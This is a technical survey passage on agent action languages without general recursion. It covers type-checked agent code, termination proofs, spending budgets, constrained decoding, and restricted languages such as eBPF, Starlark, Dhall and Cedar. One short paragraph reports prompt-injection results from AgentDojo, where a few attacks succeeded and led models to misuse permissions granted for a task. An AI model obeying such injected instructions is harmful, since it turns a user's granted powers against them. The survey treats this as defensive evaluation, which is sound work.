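The code has type Int, so it passes the type checker, and the model can write the same code again the next time. The loop can therefore run forever, as `fix (λx: Int. x)` does, even though both have type Int. ELBA, the Haskell library by Zhou and colleagues, also allows this. Its standing instructions tell the model not to answer with a bare call that forwards the whole problem to a sub-agent, but no type enforces that instruction.

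*LACUNA* states that its type system does not cover limits on recursion, time and memory. It notes that a hard task and an accidental endless recursion can look alike from the outside. Its runtime counts how deeply the holes are nested and raises an error at a limit that the user may set or leave open.

The results were mixed. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, each model worked once with LACUNA and once with ordinary tool calls:

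| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Flash, tool calls | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| All 392 tasks | 90.0% | 76.0% | 33.2% | 29.1% |

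The paper's abstract describes DeepSeek's 76.0% as on par with the baseline, but a gap of 14 percentage points over 392 tasks is too large to be chance. Part of the difficulty was writing correct Scala. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's attempts on the retail tasks and 89% of Gemini's on the telecom tasks. Giving up recursion can't explain the gap, because the models could use all of Scala, including `while`.

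The second test used 830 hard research questions. DeepSeek answered 27.1% of them correctly, with an average of 15.5 searches per question. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code, and two thirds of the questions needed no retry. The paper concludes that type checking does not reduce accuracy here. This may be true, but the test can't show it because the paper reports no run of the same model without type checking.

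LACUNA was also tested against the attacks in AgentDojo. Of 949 attacks, 7 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 succeeded with o4-mini-high. The types limit an agent to the permissions its developer grants for a task, but an attacker can still get the model to misuse one of those permissions.

### A soundness proof that counts depth

ELBA's agents can also call the model again from inside their programs. A bibliography agent might fetch one search result, look at it, and pass it to a new `agent` call that decides what to do next. Because this call sits inside a program of type `BibIO ()`, Haskell gives it the same type, so the sub-agent must obey the same rules as its parent. A parent can impose stricter rules on a sub-agent but not looser ones.

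Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee the host language's types give about ordinary programs also holds for programs with agent calls. A guarantee here is a statement about traces, such as "the program writes only records from DBLP". A trace is the sequence of tool calls a program makes.

In the proof, every agent call carries a limit on the depth of further calls:

```
agent_0       returns Nothing

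agent_(n+1)   asks the model for a program
              whose own agent calls have depth at most n.
              If the program type-checks, the call returns its result.
              If not, it returns Nothing.
```

The theorem holds even if the model behaves badly. The model can be any computable function from prompts to programs, as long as the programs stay within the depth limit.

The proof turns a program with agent calls into an ordinary program of the host language. It replaces each call `agent_n` with a function `a_n` that queries the model, checks the reply and passes it to `eval`, which runs program text. Each function is defined using only lower-numbered ones (`a_3` uses `a_0`, `a_1` and `a_2`), so the definitions aren't circular. Induction on the depth shows that the new program makes the same tool calls as the old one. It also has the same type, and because it is an ordinary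 program, the host language's guarantee applies to it.

Making the host language total would not let the proof guarantee termination, because traces contain only tool calls. A program that loops forever without calling a tool has the same empty trace as a program that stops at once, so a guarantee about traces can cover whether an agent makes finitely many tool calls, but not whether it stops.

The second obstacle is `eval`, which requires the host language to run its own programs, including those that use `eval` themselves. Haskell can do this, but the diagonal argument shows that a total language, in which every program terminates, can't. The proof therefore applies only to host languages that allow nonterminating programs.

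### Evaluation outside the language

A designer can avoid the second obstacle by taking evaluation out of the language. The agent's programs are written in a total language, but the harness that checks and runs them is written in Python or Haskell. Programs can then call `agent_n` as a built-in operation, like any other tool, and don't need to contain an evaluator.

Termination now needs a separate proof, which can use the same induction on depth if we assume that the model, the type checker and the other tools always return.

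At depth 0, an agent call returns Nothing immediately. A program whose calls all have depth 0 is an ordinary program of the total language with one extra built-in operation that always returns, so it terminates.

Now suppose that all programs with calls of depth at most n stop. A call of depth n + 1 queries the model, checks the reply and runs a program whose own calls have depth at most n. Each of these steps ends, so the call returns. It has become another built-in operation that always returns a value of the right type, and therefore every program that uses it stops too. (The model may return a function, which could cause trouble only when the outer program calls it. For this reason the induction has to carry Tait's stronger property, reducibility, instead of mere stopping.)

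The construction resembles Turner's hierarchy of total languages, in which each language can interpret the one below it. The depth limit sets how many levels the agent may use.

The argument depends on the harness enforcing the depth limit. If a program could choose the depth of its own sub-agents, or start a new agent through a tool such as `run_file`, the depth count would start over.

### Limits on the whole tree of calls

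A depth limit guarantees that the recursion ends, but it can still allow an enormous number of model calls. The experiments with LACUNA's research questions allowed a depth of 128. If every piece of code contained two holes, that would permit 2¹²⁸ − 1 model calls, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The experiments also limited each question to 600 seconds, and this time limit was the effective protection against excessive calls.

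A budget shared by all the agents works better. If the user provides 10 dollars and each model call costs at least one cent, there can be at most 1,000 calls, whether they form a long chain or a wide tree. The programs run between calls are written in a total language, so they always terminate. The whole agent therefore stops, even without a depth limit. The budget also suits tasks that need many small steps in a row, which a depth limit would cut off.

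Two sub-agents that share a budget and run at the same time may both see enough money left for one more call, and both spend it. *Token Budgets* attributes 11 cases in its catalog to such races. Its spending cap uses types to prevent them. A parent agent must split its budget before delegating, and the compiler then rejects any code that tries to use the original. In the paper's test, a careless Python version overspent in all 30 runs, while three careful versions, including a Python counter with a lock, never did. A careful programmer can therefore prevent overspending without the types, but the types stop the careless version from compiling.

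The system has to estimate what a call will cost before making it. By default, it sets aside four to six times the real cost, so it may refuse a call that the agent could have afforded. It also can't guarantee the spending limit for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning and the usual output limit doesn't control its length.

Repairs also use up an agent's budget. On the retail tasks, DeepSeek had to rewrite rejected code about seven times per task, and an agent with a single limit of 20 rounds could use most of them fixing type errors. *LLMEffect A Type System for Securing LLM API Boundaries* (2026) proposes separate limits for steps that make progress and for recovering from errors. A developer can then allow a long task without allowing a long series of failed attempts.

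### Agents that should keep running

Some agents are meant to run indefinitely. A support agent should answer every message for as long as the company exists, so a limit on its total number of rounds would be a flaw. Its users need each answer to arrive.

Total languages can express this with codata, which Turner included in his 1995 proposal. Ordinary data, such as a list of bills, is finite, and a program works through it until nothing is left. Codata may be infinite, and a program produces it piece by piece as someone asks for it. A support agent turns an endless stream of messages into an endless stream of replies:

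```
replies (mail : rest)  =  answer mail : replies rest
```

The colon attaches one item to the front of a stream. This definition never finishes, because there is always more mail. But once a message has arrived, the next reply takes only finitely many steps, provided that `answer` returns. This property is called productivity, which means that every request for the next piece of an endless stream gets a result after finitely many steps.

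A checker can enforce productivity with a rule that mirrors the one for finite data. A function that consumes data must remove something from its input before it calls itself. A function that produces codata must put something into its output first. In `replies`, the recursive call comes after the colon, behind a reply that the agent has already delivered, so the checker accepts it. It rejects this version, which skips spam:

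```
replies (mail : rest)  =  if spam mail  then  replies rest
                          else  answer mail : replies rest
```

If all future messages are spam, whoever is waiting for the next reply will wait forever. It is the search for a free Saturday in another form, and the agent can solve it by reporting every message, including those it ignores:

```
replies (mail : rest)  =  if spam mail  then  Ignored : replies rest
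                          else  answer mail : replies rest
```

The agent that watches for a refund fits the same pattern. Its output is a stream of daily status reports, and the harness or the user decides how many to request. The harness's `while True` loop is harmless here because the user wants the agent to run indefinitely and the type checker guarantees that each round ends.

The function `answer` may itself need several model calls, so a long-running agent can combine an unlimited outer loop with a limited inner one, such as `fix_20` or a loop with a budget of 50 cents per message. LACUNA's customer-service tests had roughly this structure. Each customer message started a new `agent` call in the same session, with at most 50 tool calls per message. The tests also limited the number of messages, which a real service wouldn't do.

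A productive agent produces each answer in finitely many steps, but, as with termination, those steps could take centuries, so each answer still needs a timeout. Productivity also doesn't limit how much an agent spends over its lifetime. If two productive support agents start answering each other's emails, each will reply to every message, as the checker guarantees, and the exchange will continue until one reaches a daily spending limit or a person notices.

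## Agents tested in languages without general recursion

Few researchers have tested what agents lose when their action language has no general recursion. The closest experiment, in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026), used agents that read very long texts. The researchers replaced the free-form Python that such agents normally write with a handful of fixed operations, and found that accuracy usually went up.

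### Recursive language models

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it makes more mistakes as the text gets longer. A recursive language model gets around this by storing the text as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code that reads parts of the text, splits it into pieces and calls the model again on each piece. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how each call opens its own context, solves a subproblem there and returns only the answer to its caller.

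Suppose a user wants to know whether more of the 1,000 quiz questions in a text ask for a number or for a description. The model can write a program that sends 50 questions at a time to a copy of itself and adds up the counts. The method does best on OOLONG, a benchmark of such counting and comparing tasks. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that the method still performed well on OOLONG at a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while models that read everything in one pass got much worse.

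As in other agents, the model decides when to stop writing programs, and it is not guaranteed to stop. Its programs may also crash or call the model far more often than necessary.

### Six plans and a menu

Roy and colleagues' system, λ-RLM, keeps the stored text but no longer lets the model program. It works in four steps:

1. The model sees the length of the text and its first 500 characters, and picks a task type from a menu of six: search, classification, aggregation, pairwise comparison, summary or multi-step question.
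2. If the text fits in the context window, the model answers directly.
3. Otherwise a planner, which is ordinary code, looks up the plan for that task type and calculates how finely to cut the text.
4. The system runs the plan once.

The plans consist of operations such as `split`, `map`, `filter` and `reduce`, which combines a list of results into one. For aggregation, the system splits the text, has the model count the categories in each piece, and adds the counts. For pairwise comparison, the model labels the entries and ordinary code forms the pairs, so a thousand entries can produce half a million pairs without extra model calls.

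The plans share this core, slightly simplified:

```
solve = fix (λf. λtext. if length text ≤ limit  then  model text
                        else  combine (map f (split k text)))
```

A short text goes to the model. A longer one gets split into k pieces, `solve` runs on each, and `combine` merges the answers.

### A termination proof based on length

The Y combinator in the paper's title can't be given a simple type. Roy and colleagues use the operator `fix` instead, so the types of their operations don't guarantee termination. If a faulty `split` returned a list containing only the original text, the list would have the right type, but `solve` would call itself on that text forever.

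The proof uses the length of the pieces as a decreasing measure. Each round divides this length by k, so a text of n tokens reaches the limit after ⌈log_k(n/limit)⌉ rounds. The proof also assumes that the model answers any text that fits in its window and that all the other operations return. In *λ_A* the developer sets the maximum number of rounds, whereas here it follows from the length of the text.

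Because the planner knows d before the run starts, the program doesn't need general recursion at all. System T could express it, given lists and the same operations:

```
solve = rec model (λn. λprev. λtext. combine (map prev (split k text))) d
```

This version starts from the model and adds d layers of splitting, one at a time. It has no `fix`, and Tait's method would prove that it terminates if the built-in operations do.

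### Counting the model calls

Take a text of a million tokens, a limit of 32,000 and k = 2:

```
1,000,000 → 500,000 → 250,000 → 125,000 → 62,500 → 31,250
```

Five rounds of halving produce 2⁵ = 32 pieces. Each piece takes one model call, and an earlier call picks the task type, for a total of 33. In general, d rounds of splitting into k parts take kᵈ + 1 calls.

Roy and colleagues present this as the exact number for every plan, but it isn't. A search plan may discard pieces before the model reads them, which saves calls. The plans for summaries and multi-step questions call the model again to combine results, and the count leaves those calls out. If the model has to merge two partial summaries at every join, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 joins, and the total is 64 calls. Such a plan still stops as long as the partial summaries fit in the window together, which the proof doesn't establish.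 (The paper's separate formula for cost does include a charge for each join.)

The paper also offers a proof that k = 2 always minimizes cost, but its own worked example contradicts this. In that example, the planner splits 131,000 tokens into five pieces of about 26,000, which takes six calls in all. With k = 2 and the same limit, the text needs three rounds of halving, which produces eight pieces and takes nine calls. The proof fails because it minimizes an upper bound on the cost, and the k that minimizes the bound may not minimize the cost itself. Roy and colleagues also list k = 2 among the poor choices when they explain why picking k at random lowered accuracy.

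A plan that terminates can still give a wrong answer. If the model reads each piece correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of reading all 32 pieces correctly is only 72%. For 320 pieces, the chance is 4%. Roy and colleagues claim that even in the worst case, accuracy falls more slowly, as a power of the text's length. But their bound multiplies together the accuracy on each piece, so it falls exponentially as the number of pieces grows.

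### Twenty-nine wins and seven losses

The experiment tested nine open-weight models on four tasks: finding one fact planted in a long text, answering questions about code repositories, OOLONG, and a harder version of OOLONG that asks for pairs of entries. The table compares average scores over the four tasks.

| Model | Free-form Python | λ-RLM | Tasks on which λ-RLM did better |
|---|---|---|---|
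| Mistral 7B | 9.7% | 28.7% | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 33.1% | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.8% | 35.7% | 4 of 4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28.1% | 45.3% | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.6% | 49.9% | 4 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.1% | 49.9% | 3 of 4 |
| Codestral 22B | 37.5% | 44.6% | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 50.1% | 58.9% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.3% | 57.9% | 1 of 4 |

λ-RLM won 29 of the 36 comparisons. Its largest average gain was 21.9 percentage points, with Qwen3 8B, and it was between 3.2 and 4.1 times faster, because it ran one prepared plan while the free-form agents often wrote code for 5 to 12 turns. The pairs task showed the biggest improvement, from an average of 17.1% to 45.7%.

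The losses fall mostly on the code questions and on the models that were best at free-form Python:

| Task | Model | Free-form Python | λ-RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions | Llama 3.1 405B | 62.1% | 55.7% |
| Code questions | Qwen3 235B | 58.6% | 54.2% |
| Code questions | Codestral 22B | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| Code questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 46.4% | 43.8% |
| OOLONG | Llama 3.1 405B | 63.8% | 61.7% |
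| OOLONG | Codestral 22B | 48.2% | 45.6% |
| Planted fact | Llama 3.1 405B | 52.4% | 49.8% |

Each gap is small, and any single loss could be chance. The code task, for example, has only 23 questions, so one question is worth more than four points. The losses are more convincing as a pattern. The largest Llama model did worse with λ-RLM on three of the four tasks, and came out ahead on average only because of the pairs task.

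Roy and colleagues explain the losses by pointing to what the stronger models did when unrestricted. They split code at function boundaries, searched with text patterns, adjusted their batch sizes, and went back to files they had already read. None of this requires general recursion, because a repository has finitely many files and a program can limit how often it rereads them. The restriction that mattered was that λ-RLM did not let these models write their own plans.

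Some of λ-RLM's results don't fit the described algorithm, which gives any text that fits in the window straight to the model. Five of the nine models have windows of 128,000 tokens, and in three of the four tasks no text is longer than that, so in those cases λ-RLM should have scored about the same as direct reading. Yet on the pairs task Llama 405B scored 0.2% by direct reading and 64.3% with λ-RLM. In the experiments, λ-RLM must have split texts that would have fitted in the window.

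### Whether the missing recursion mattered

We can't tell from the experiment what removing recursion does, because the model's job also changed from writing a program to picking an item from a menu. When Roy and colleagues put free-form code back into λ-RLM, Qwen3 8B's score on OOLONG fell by 24.2 points. But that change recreates the free-form agent, so the comparison has the same problem.

The models' poor programming probably explains much of the gain. Codestral, a model trained for code, beat Mistral 7B by 28 points when both wrote Python and by 16 points when neither did. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models write far better code. The stronger models tested did worse with fixed plans. If that pattern holds, current models would gain less from them and might do worse.

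Other tests of recursive language models measure whether recursive calls help, which is a different question. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on long-text problems with and without a recursive system around it. With the system, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a version of OOLONG and by 5 to 15 points on three other benchmarks. However, the recursive system was not held to the same computing budget as the plain model, and the plain model did not write programs. In *π²* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B averaged 43.2% with recursive calls, against 42.2% after special training on long texts. Combining the two raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others.

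The comparison between CaMeL and ELBA is more relevant, since without security policies CaMeL's agents nearly matched ELBA's on the Slack tasks, although they had neither `while` nor recursion. But the systems also differed in that ELBA's agents could call the model in the middle of a program. Direct tool calling removes control flow altogether. This seldom helped the models that Patel and colleagues tested, though the harness loop still let the model repeat a step any number of times.

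A controlled test would use the same model, tools and prompt in two conditions, with the agent writing Python in both. In one condition, the harness would reject any program that contains a `while` loop or a recursive function and require a new one. An easier first step would be to count these constructs in programs that agents have already written and check how many could be replaced by a loop with a limit. This would provide a measured figure for agents, whereas Turner could only estimate the figure for human programmers.

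### λ-Tool

*λ-Tool* (Shah, 2026) is a language that would suit such a test. The model writes its own programs, and the language has no recursion and no `while`. It is close to the simply typed lambda calculus with numbers, text, lists and records added. Here is the budget script from the beginning, for a tool that returns a whole department at once:

```
tool get_budgets: String -{Read}-> {staff: List {name: String, spent: Int, limit: Int}};

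let over = fn p: {name: String, spent: Int, limit: Int} => p.spent > p.limit in
match exec tool get_budgets "sales" {
  Ok(r)  => filter over r.staff,
  Err(e) => []: {name: String, spent: Int, limit: Int}
}
```

The first line declares the tool, and the arrow `-{Read}->` means that calling it reads data. A tool call can fail, so the program must handle both success and failure. If the model omitted the `Err` line or wrote `p.budget` for a field that doesn't exist, the type checker would reject the program before any tool ran.

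Four operations replace loops:

| Operation | What it does | May it call tools? |
|---|---|---|
| `map` | Applies a function to every item | No |
| `filter` | Keeps the items that pass a test | No |
| `fold` | Combines the items into one value, step by step | No |
| `traverse` | Applies a function to every item and stops at the first error | Yes |

Every loop in λ-Tool works through a finite list, so programs stop if the tools return. Division by zero returns 0, as in Turner's proposal. λ-Tool also has single-use values, which a program must use exactly once. A developer can require one for each payment, and the checker then rejects any program that pays twice with the same value. This doesn't prevent a repeated payment if the harness runs the whole program again.

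The restrictions rule out some useful loops as well as endless ones. Suppose a search tool returns one page of results and a code for requesting the next. A Python agent would loop until there are no more pages. In λ-Tool, `fold` can carry the code from one step to the next but can't call the tool, while `traverse` can call the tool but carries nothing over. The model would have to write out a fixed number of calls by hand, or build the repetition from nested functions as Church numerals do. Stopping early is also awkward. A `traverse` over 24 months of a wedding venue's calendar makes all 24 calls even if the first month has a free Saturday. A total language could avoid both problems with a loop that has a limit, can call tools and passes a value from one step to the next.

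λ-Tool's interpreter accepts an optional step budget. The language has ordinary function types, so it can express the tower of twos, and users need some protection against programs that stop too late.

Shah's repository lists 178 tests of the type checker and interpreter, some of which generate random well-typed programs, 200,000 in total. They check whether the language's guarantees hold. They don't measure how well a model can write the language or how many tasks an agent completes with it.

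### Teaching a model an unfamiliar language

Models are trained on enormous amounts of Python and almost no code in languages like λ-Tool. The simplest remedy, used in ELBA and *LACUNA*, is to send compiler errors back to the model. How well this works varies a great deal. ELBA's agents rarely needed a retry, while some models in the *LACUNA* tests had most of their code rejected.

Newer models aren't always better at following an unfamiliar format. Ronacher found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 often invented extra fields when they called the coding agent Pi's editing tool. Older Claude models did not do this. The edits were usually correct, but Pi had to reject the calls and ask the model to try again.

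Type-constrained decoding prevents type errors while the model is still writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. Constrained decoding checks each drawn token and, if no valid program could begin with the text so far plus that token, discards it and draws another. Checking grammar this way is fairly easy, but *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that only 6% of the compiler errors in the tested models' TypeScript were grammar errors, while 94% were type errors.

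To catch type errors, the checker must work out whether an unfinished expression can still become one of the right type. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` takes text. Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote a comma next, which ended the argument with the wrong type. The checker forbids the comma, searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows the dot.

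Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short programming problems. The table shows three of them, each of which wrote 636 programs.

| | Compiler errors, unconstrained | Compiler errors, constrained | Correct programs, unconstrained | Correct programs, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
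| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Across all six models, the constraint removed about three quarters of the compiler errors on these problems and more than half on a second set. It helped much less with correctness. With Gemma 2 2B, 59 more programs compiled, but only about seven more gave the right answers. With Qwen2.5 32B, 15 more compiled and about 14 more were correct. The constraint helps most when a capable model takes the right approach but makes a type error. It also increased the typical time per program by about 40% to 50%.

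Most of the remaining errors came from models that never finished writing. In one case, CodeLlama began to call `sort` on a number, which has no such operation. The checker blocked `sort`, and the model wrote `toString` instead, then kept adding operations until it reached the length limit. The method guarantees a well-typed program only if the model finishes writing it, and the constraint itself can cause a model to loop.

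The programs may also run forever. Mündler and colleagues built their method on a simply typed but Turing-complete language. An engineer could adapt the method to a total language by forbidding `while`, making a function's name unavailable inside its own body so that the function can't call itself, and blocking the less obvious ways to write recursion.

Constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. It also needs a checker for unfinished programs, and ordinary compilers accept only finished ones. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements. Its system fills the gaps in an unfinished program with placeholders of the right types and gives the result to an ordinary compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can revise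 what it has written.

One example is a Rust function that takes a reference to a message's header, deletes the header, and then tries to use the reference, which Rust forbids. With ordinary feedback, the model gets the error after finishing the function. Generative compilation reports it about four and a half lines earlier, as soon as the model starts to use the reference. Constrained decoding would also react at that point, but only by blocking the next character. The sensible repair is to copy the header before deleting it, and the model couldn't go back to do that.

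Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on translating C programs to Rust and on using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, early feedback left fewer compiler errors and produced more correct programs than feedback at the end. Rust is an especially demanding case because its compiler has more than 600,000 lines of code. A language as small as λ-Tool would need a far simpler checker, so either method should be easier to build for it.

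## Restricted languages in operating systems, build tools and access control

Programmers have worked in restricted languages for years, though experiments with agents in them are recent. Four of these languages are meant to guarantee that programs stop, each by a different method.

| Language | What people write in it | What prevents endless programs |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF | Extensions to the Linux kernel | A verifier that analyzes each program before it runs, plus limits at run time |
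| Starlark | Build files | No `while`, and an interpreter that blocks recursive calls |
| Dhall | Configuration files | A type checker |
| Cedar | Rules about who may access what | A grammar without loops or function definitions |

### eBPF: from no loops to a timer

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and an error there can crash the whole machine. eBPF lets users add programs to a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. As *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains, each program must pass a verifier before it runs at a fixed point in the kernel's work. A program that never finished there could make the machine unusable.

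For years the verifier avoided this by rejecting every program that contained a loop. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, called this heavy-handed because it also excluded many useful programs. Programmers got around the ban by having the compiler unroll loops, so that a loop of ten rounds became ten copies of its body. Unrolling makes programs longer and works only if the number of rounds is known in advance.

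The ban ended in 2019 with Linux 5.3. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, had the verifier simulate every round of a loop instead. The verifier doesn't need the exact input for this because, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, it tracks the range of values that each storage location could hold. Here is a simplified program that scans a network packet:

```
n = packet_length            # n is between 0 and 65,535
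if n > 100:  n = 100         # n is between 0 and 100
for i in range(n):  inspect(packet[i])
```

With the second line, the verifier has to simulate at most 100 rounds of the loop. Without it, there could be 65,535 rounds, or about 1.3 million instructions at 20 per round. The verifier stops after exploring 1 million instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, so it would reject the program even though the loop always ends. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes this as a common mistake and recommends scanning only the start of the packet. The 24-month limit made the wedding venue search acceptable in a similar way.

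Kernel developers then added ways to bound longer loops with less work for the verifier. Linux 5.17 introduced `bpf_loop`, a kernel function that runs a loop body up to 2²³ times, or about 8 million. The function counts the iterations, so the verifier doesn't simulate them. Nesting these loops multiplies their limits. Two nested loops can run about 70 trillion iterations, which would take more than 19 hours at a billion iterations per second.

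Linux 6.4 added iterators, which hand a program one item at a time. At each request for an item, the verifier checks two cases: either no items are left and the loop ends, or the body runs on the next item and the program requests another. Once a pass through the body adds no possible values to those the verifier has already covered, later passes can't either, so the body is safe however often it runs. A type checker used similar reasoning to approve `nag`, the function that sent endless reminders, and neither check shows that the loop ends. The verifier relies on the kernel's own iterator to run out of items eventually.

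Some loops have no natural bound, such as one that waits for another processor to release a shared resource. The kernel already had an instruction that ended such loops after 8 million rounds. In 2025, the patch series *Timed may_goto* replaced this count with a time limit so that waiting loops would not end too early. The kernel once rejected even a loop of ten rounds, but it now accepts loops that only a timer is certain to end. Starovoitov noted when merging the patches that a loop with a complex body can overrun the limit, and left a bound on the whole program's running time to future work. Guo (2026), in *LoongArch*, proposed the same timer for another family of processors.

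### Errors in the eBPF verifier

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 520 (19%) were in the verifier and two thirds were in the runtime, which executes programs after the verifier has accepted them. Memory bounds were involved in 735 of the vulnerabilities, and excessive iteration or uncontrolled recursion in only 67 (2.4%). Most of the data comes from fixes to the kernel's code, so the counts reflect what developers found and fixed, not how often attackers exploited each kind of error.

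One of the verifier's errors arose when the language grew. Kernel developers added new kinds of pointer (values that refer to a place in memory), but one of the verifier's restrictions didn't cover all of them. As a result, the verifier could be wrong about a value in a program and accept the program even though it accessed forbidden memory.

The verifier also rejects safe programs, because its estimates of possible values are imprecise. An earlier project, BCF, let the verifier accept such a program if it came with a proof of the missing facts. A second checker inside the kernel examined these proofs. While formalizing such checkers, *Keel* (2026) found 13 previously unknown bugs in the existing one, some of which could cause it to accept unsafe programs. *Keel* replaced it with a checker proved correct in Lean.

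A program may also pass a correct check and still do harm. *Heimdall* (2026), a system that uses a language model to rewrite eBPF programs in Rust, found nine bugs in real programs that the verifier had accepted. The worst exposed kernel memory to ordinary software. Developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them.

### Starlark: build files without recursion

Google's build tool Bazel turns a project's source code into finished software. Programmers describe the parts of the project in Starlark, a small language similar to Python. Bazel has to evaluate these files before it can build the project, so a file that never finished evaluating would block the build. Bazel's *Starlark Language* gives the broader aims of keeping the language small, simple and thread-safe, meaning that Bazel can safely evaluate many files at once. For similar reasons, build files can't read other files or contact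 the network, restrictions that OSInet's *Starlark* lists among the differences from Python.

Starlark has no `while`, and a `for` loop must run over a finite sequence. A program can't change a list while looping over it, so it can't make the loop run forever by appending to the list, as it could in Python. Starlark has no static types that could rule out self-application, so the interpreter checks for recursion at run time. It reports an error if a program calls a function before an earlier call to the same function has finished. The Go version compares the functions' code instead of the function values, because the Y combinator could otherwise defeat the check.

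This check also blocks some harmless programs. Suppose a programmer writes a helper that applies a function to every item in a list, then uses it on a list of lists. The inner call begins before the outer one has finished, so the interpreter reports recursion, even though the program would have stopped.

Programmers use loops instead. The documentation for Starlark's Go version computes Fibonacci numbers, a standard example of recursion, with a `for` loop over a finite list. A similar function looks like this:

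```
def fibonacci(n):
    numbers = [0, 1]
    for _ in range(n - 2):
        numbers.append(numbers[-2] + numbers[-1])
    return numbers
```

The number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts, and the loop may add to `numbers` because it isn't looping over that list. Walking through nested folders is more awkward, because nobody knows in advance how many there are. A programmer can keep a list of folders still to visit and set a very high limit:

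```
todo = [root]
for _ in range(1000000):
    if not todo: break
    todo.extend(subfolders(todo.pop()))
```

If the limit is too low, the loop ends without an error and leaves the remaining folders unvisited, unless the programmer remembers to check for this.

Some Starlark users evidently want recursion and unbounded loops. The help page of Project Star*, an application that embeds Starlark, describes both as unsupported only "by default", and Starlark's Go implementation has an option that allows them. Bazel's users need them less because a build file only describes the work, which Bazel then does by running compilers and scripts. These programs can be written in any language and may run forever.

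### Dhall: what guaranteed termination buys

Configuration files contain a program's settings, such as which servers to contact. Formats like JSON can only list data, so people end up copying the same settings many times. Dhall adds functions, types and imports. Its creator, Gonzalez (2020), in *Dhall*, describes it as originally an academic exercise to find out whether people would put up with programmable configuration that isn't Turing-complete. Here is a small example:

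```
let server = \(name : Text) -> { host = name ++ ".example.com", port = 8080 }
in  [ server "mail", server "shop" ]
```

It evaluates to plain data:

```
[ { host = "mail.example.com", port = 8080 }
, { host = "shop.example.com", port = 8080 } ]
```

According to the post that announced the language (Haskell for all, 2016), the main benefit of termination is that a file whose type is a list of records like these will evaluate to such a list, no matter how complicated the file becomes. In a language with `fix`, a file of the same type might never produce anything.

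The guarantee also lets a user who reorganizes a file have Dhall fully evaluate the old and new versions and compare the results to see whether any setting has changed. This works best when the result is plain data, since two functions can look different and behave identically.

According to its website, Dhall should be safe even with code from malicious authors, and any failure of this counts as a bug in the specification. Much of that safety comes from banning arbitrary side effects, and a language with recursion could ban them too. The website also says that programs never hang, although Gonzalez has acknowledged that some short functions would in practice never finish. The termination guarantee also doesn't cover waiting for an import from a slow server.

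In exchange, Dhall programmers give up recursive functions and directly recursive types. They can process lists with built-in operations, but they must encode a folder tree of unknown depth in the style of Church numerals. Dhall has kept its ban on general recursion. When the language is too restrictive, users can easily switch to Python to generate JSON or a similar format, which most software reads.

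### Cedar: questions about every possible request

Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules. When an application sends a request, such as "may Anna edit this document?", Cedar checks it against a set of policies and allows it if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The language leaves out general loops and side effects to make policies fast to evaluate and easy to analyze (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

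AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows the kind of question this makes answerable. A shop has an AI agent that can grant bulk discounts, and an administrator changes the rule for limited editions:

```
old:  quantity ≥ 50  and not  limited
new:  quantity ≥ 50  and not  (limited and quantity > 200)
```

The extra condition may look like a tightening. To find out, the analysis looks for a request that the new rule permits and the old one doesn't:

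```
quantity ≥ 50  and not  (limited and quantity > 200)
and not  (quantity ≥ 50  and not  limited)
```

It passes this formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. An order for 73 limited-edition items makes this formula true, so the change has loosened the rule. If the solver had found no such values, it would have proved that the change doesn't loosen the rule for any possible request, which testing cannot do.

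Cedar can turn any policy into a formula of fixed size because a policy has no loops. If a policy could loop through an order to add up the prices, the formula would need one copy of the loop body per item, and an order can have any number of items. Requiring every loop to terminate would not be enough, because questions about how a program behaves across all inputs are undecidable in general even for System T, where every program terminates.

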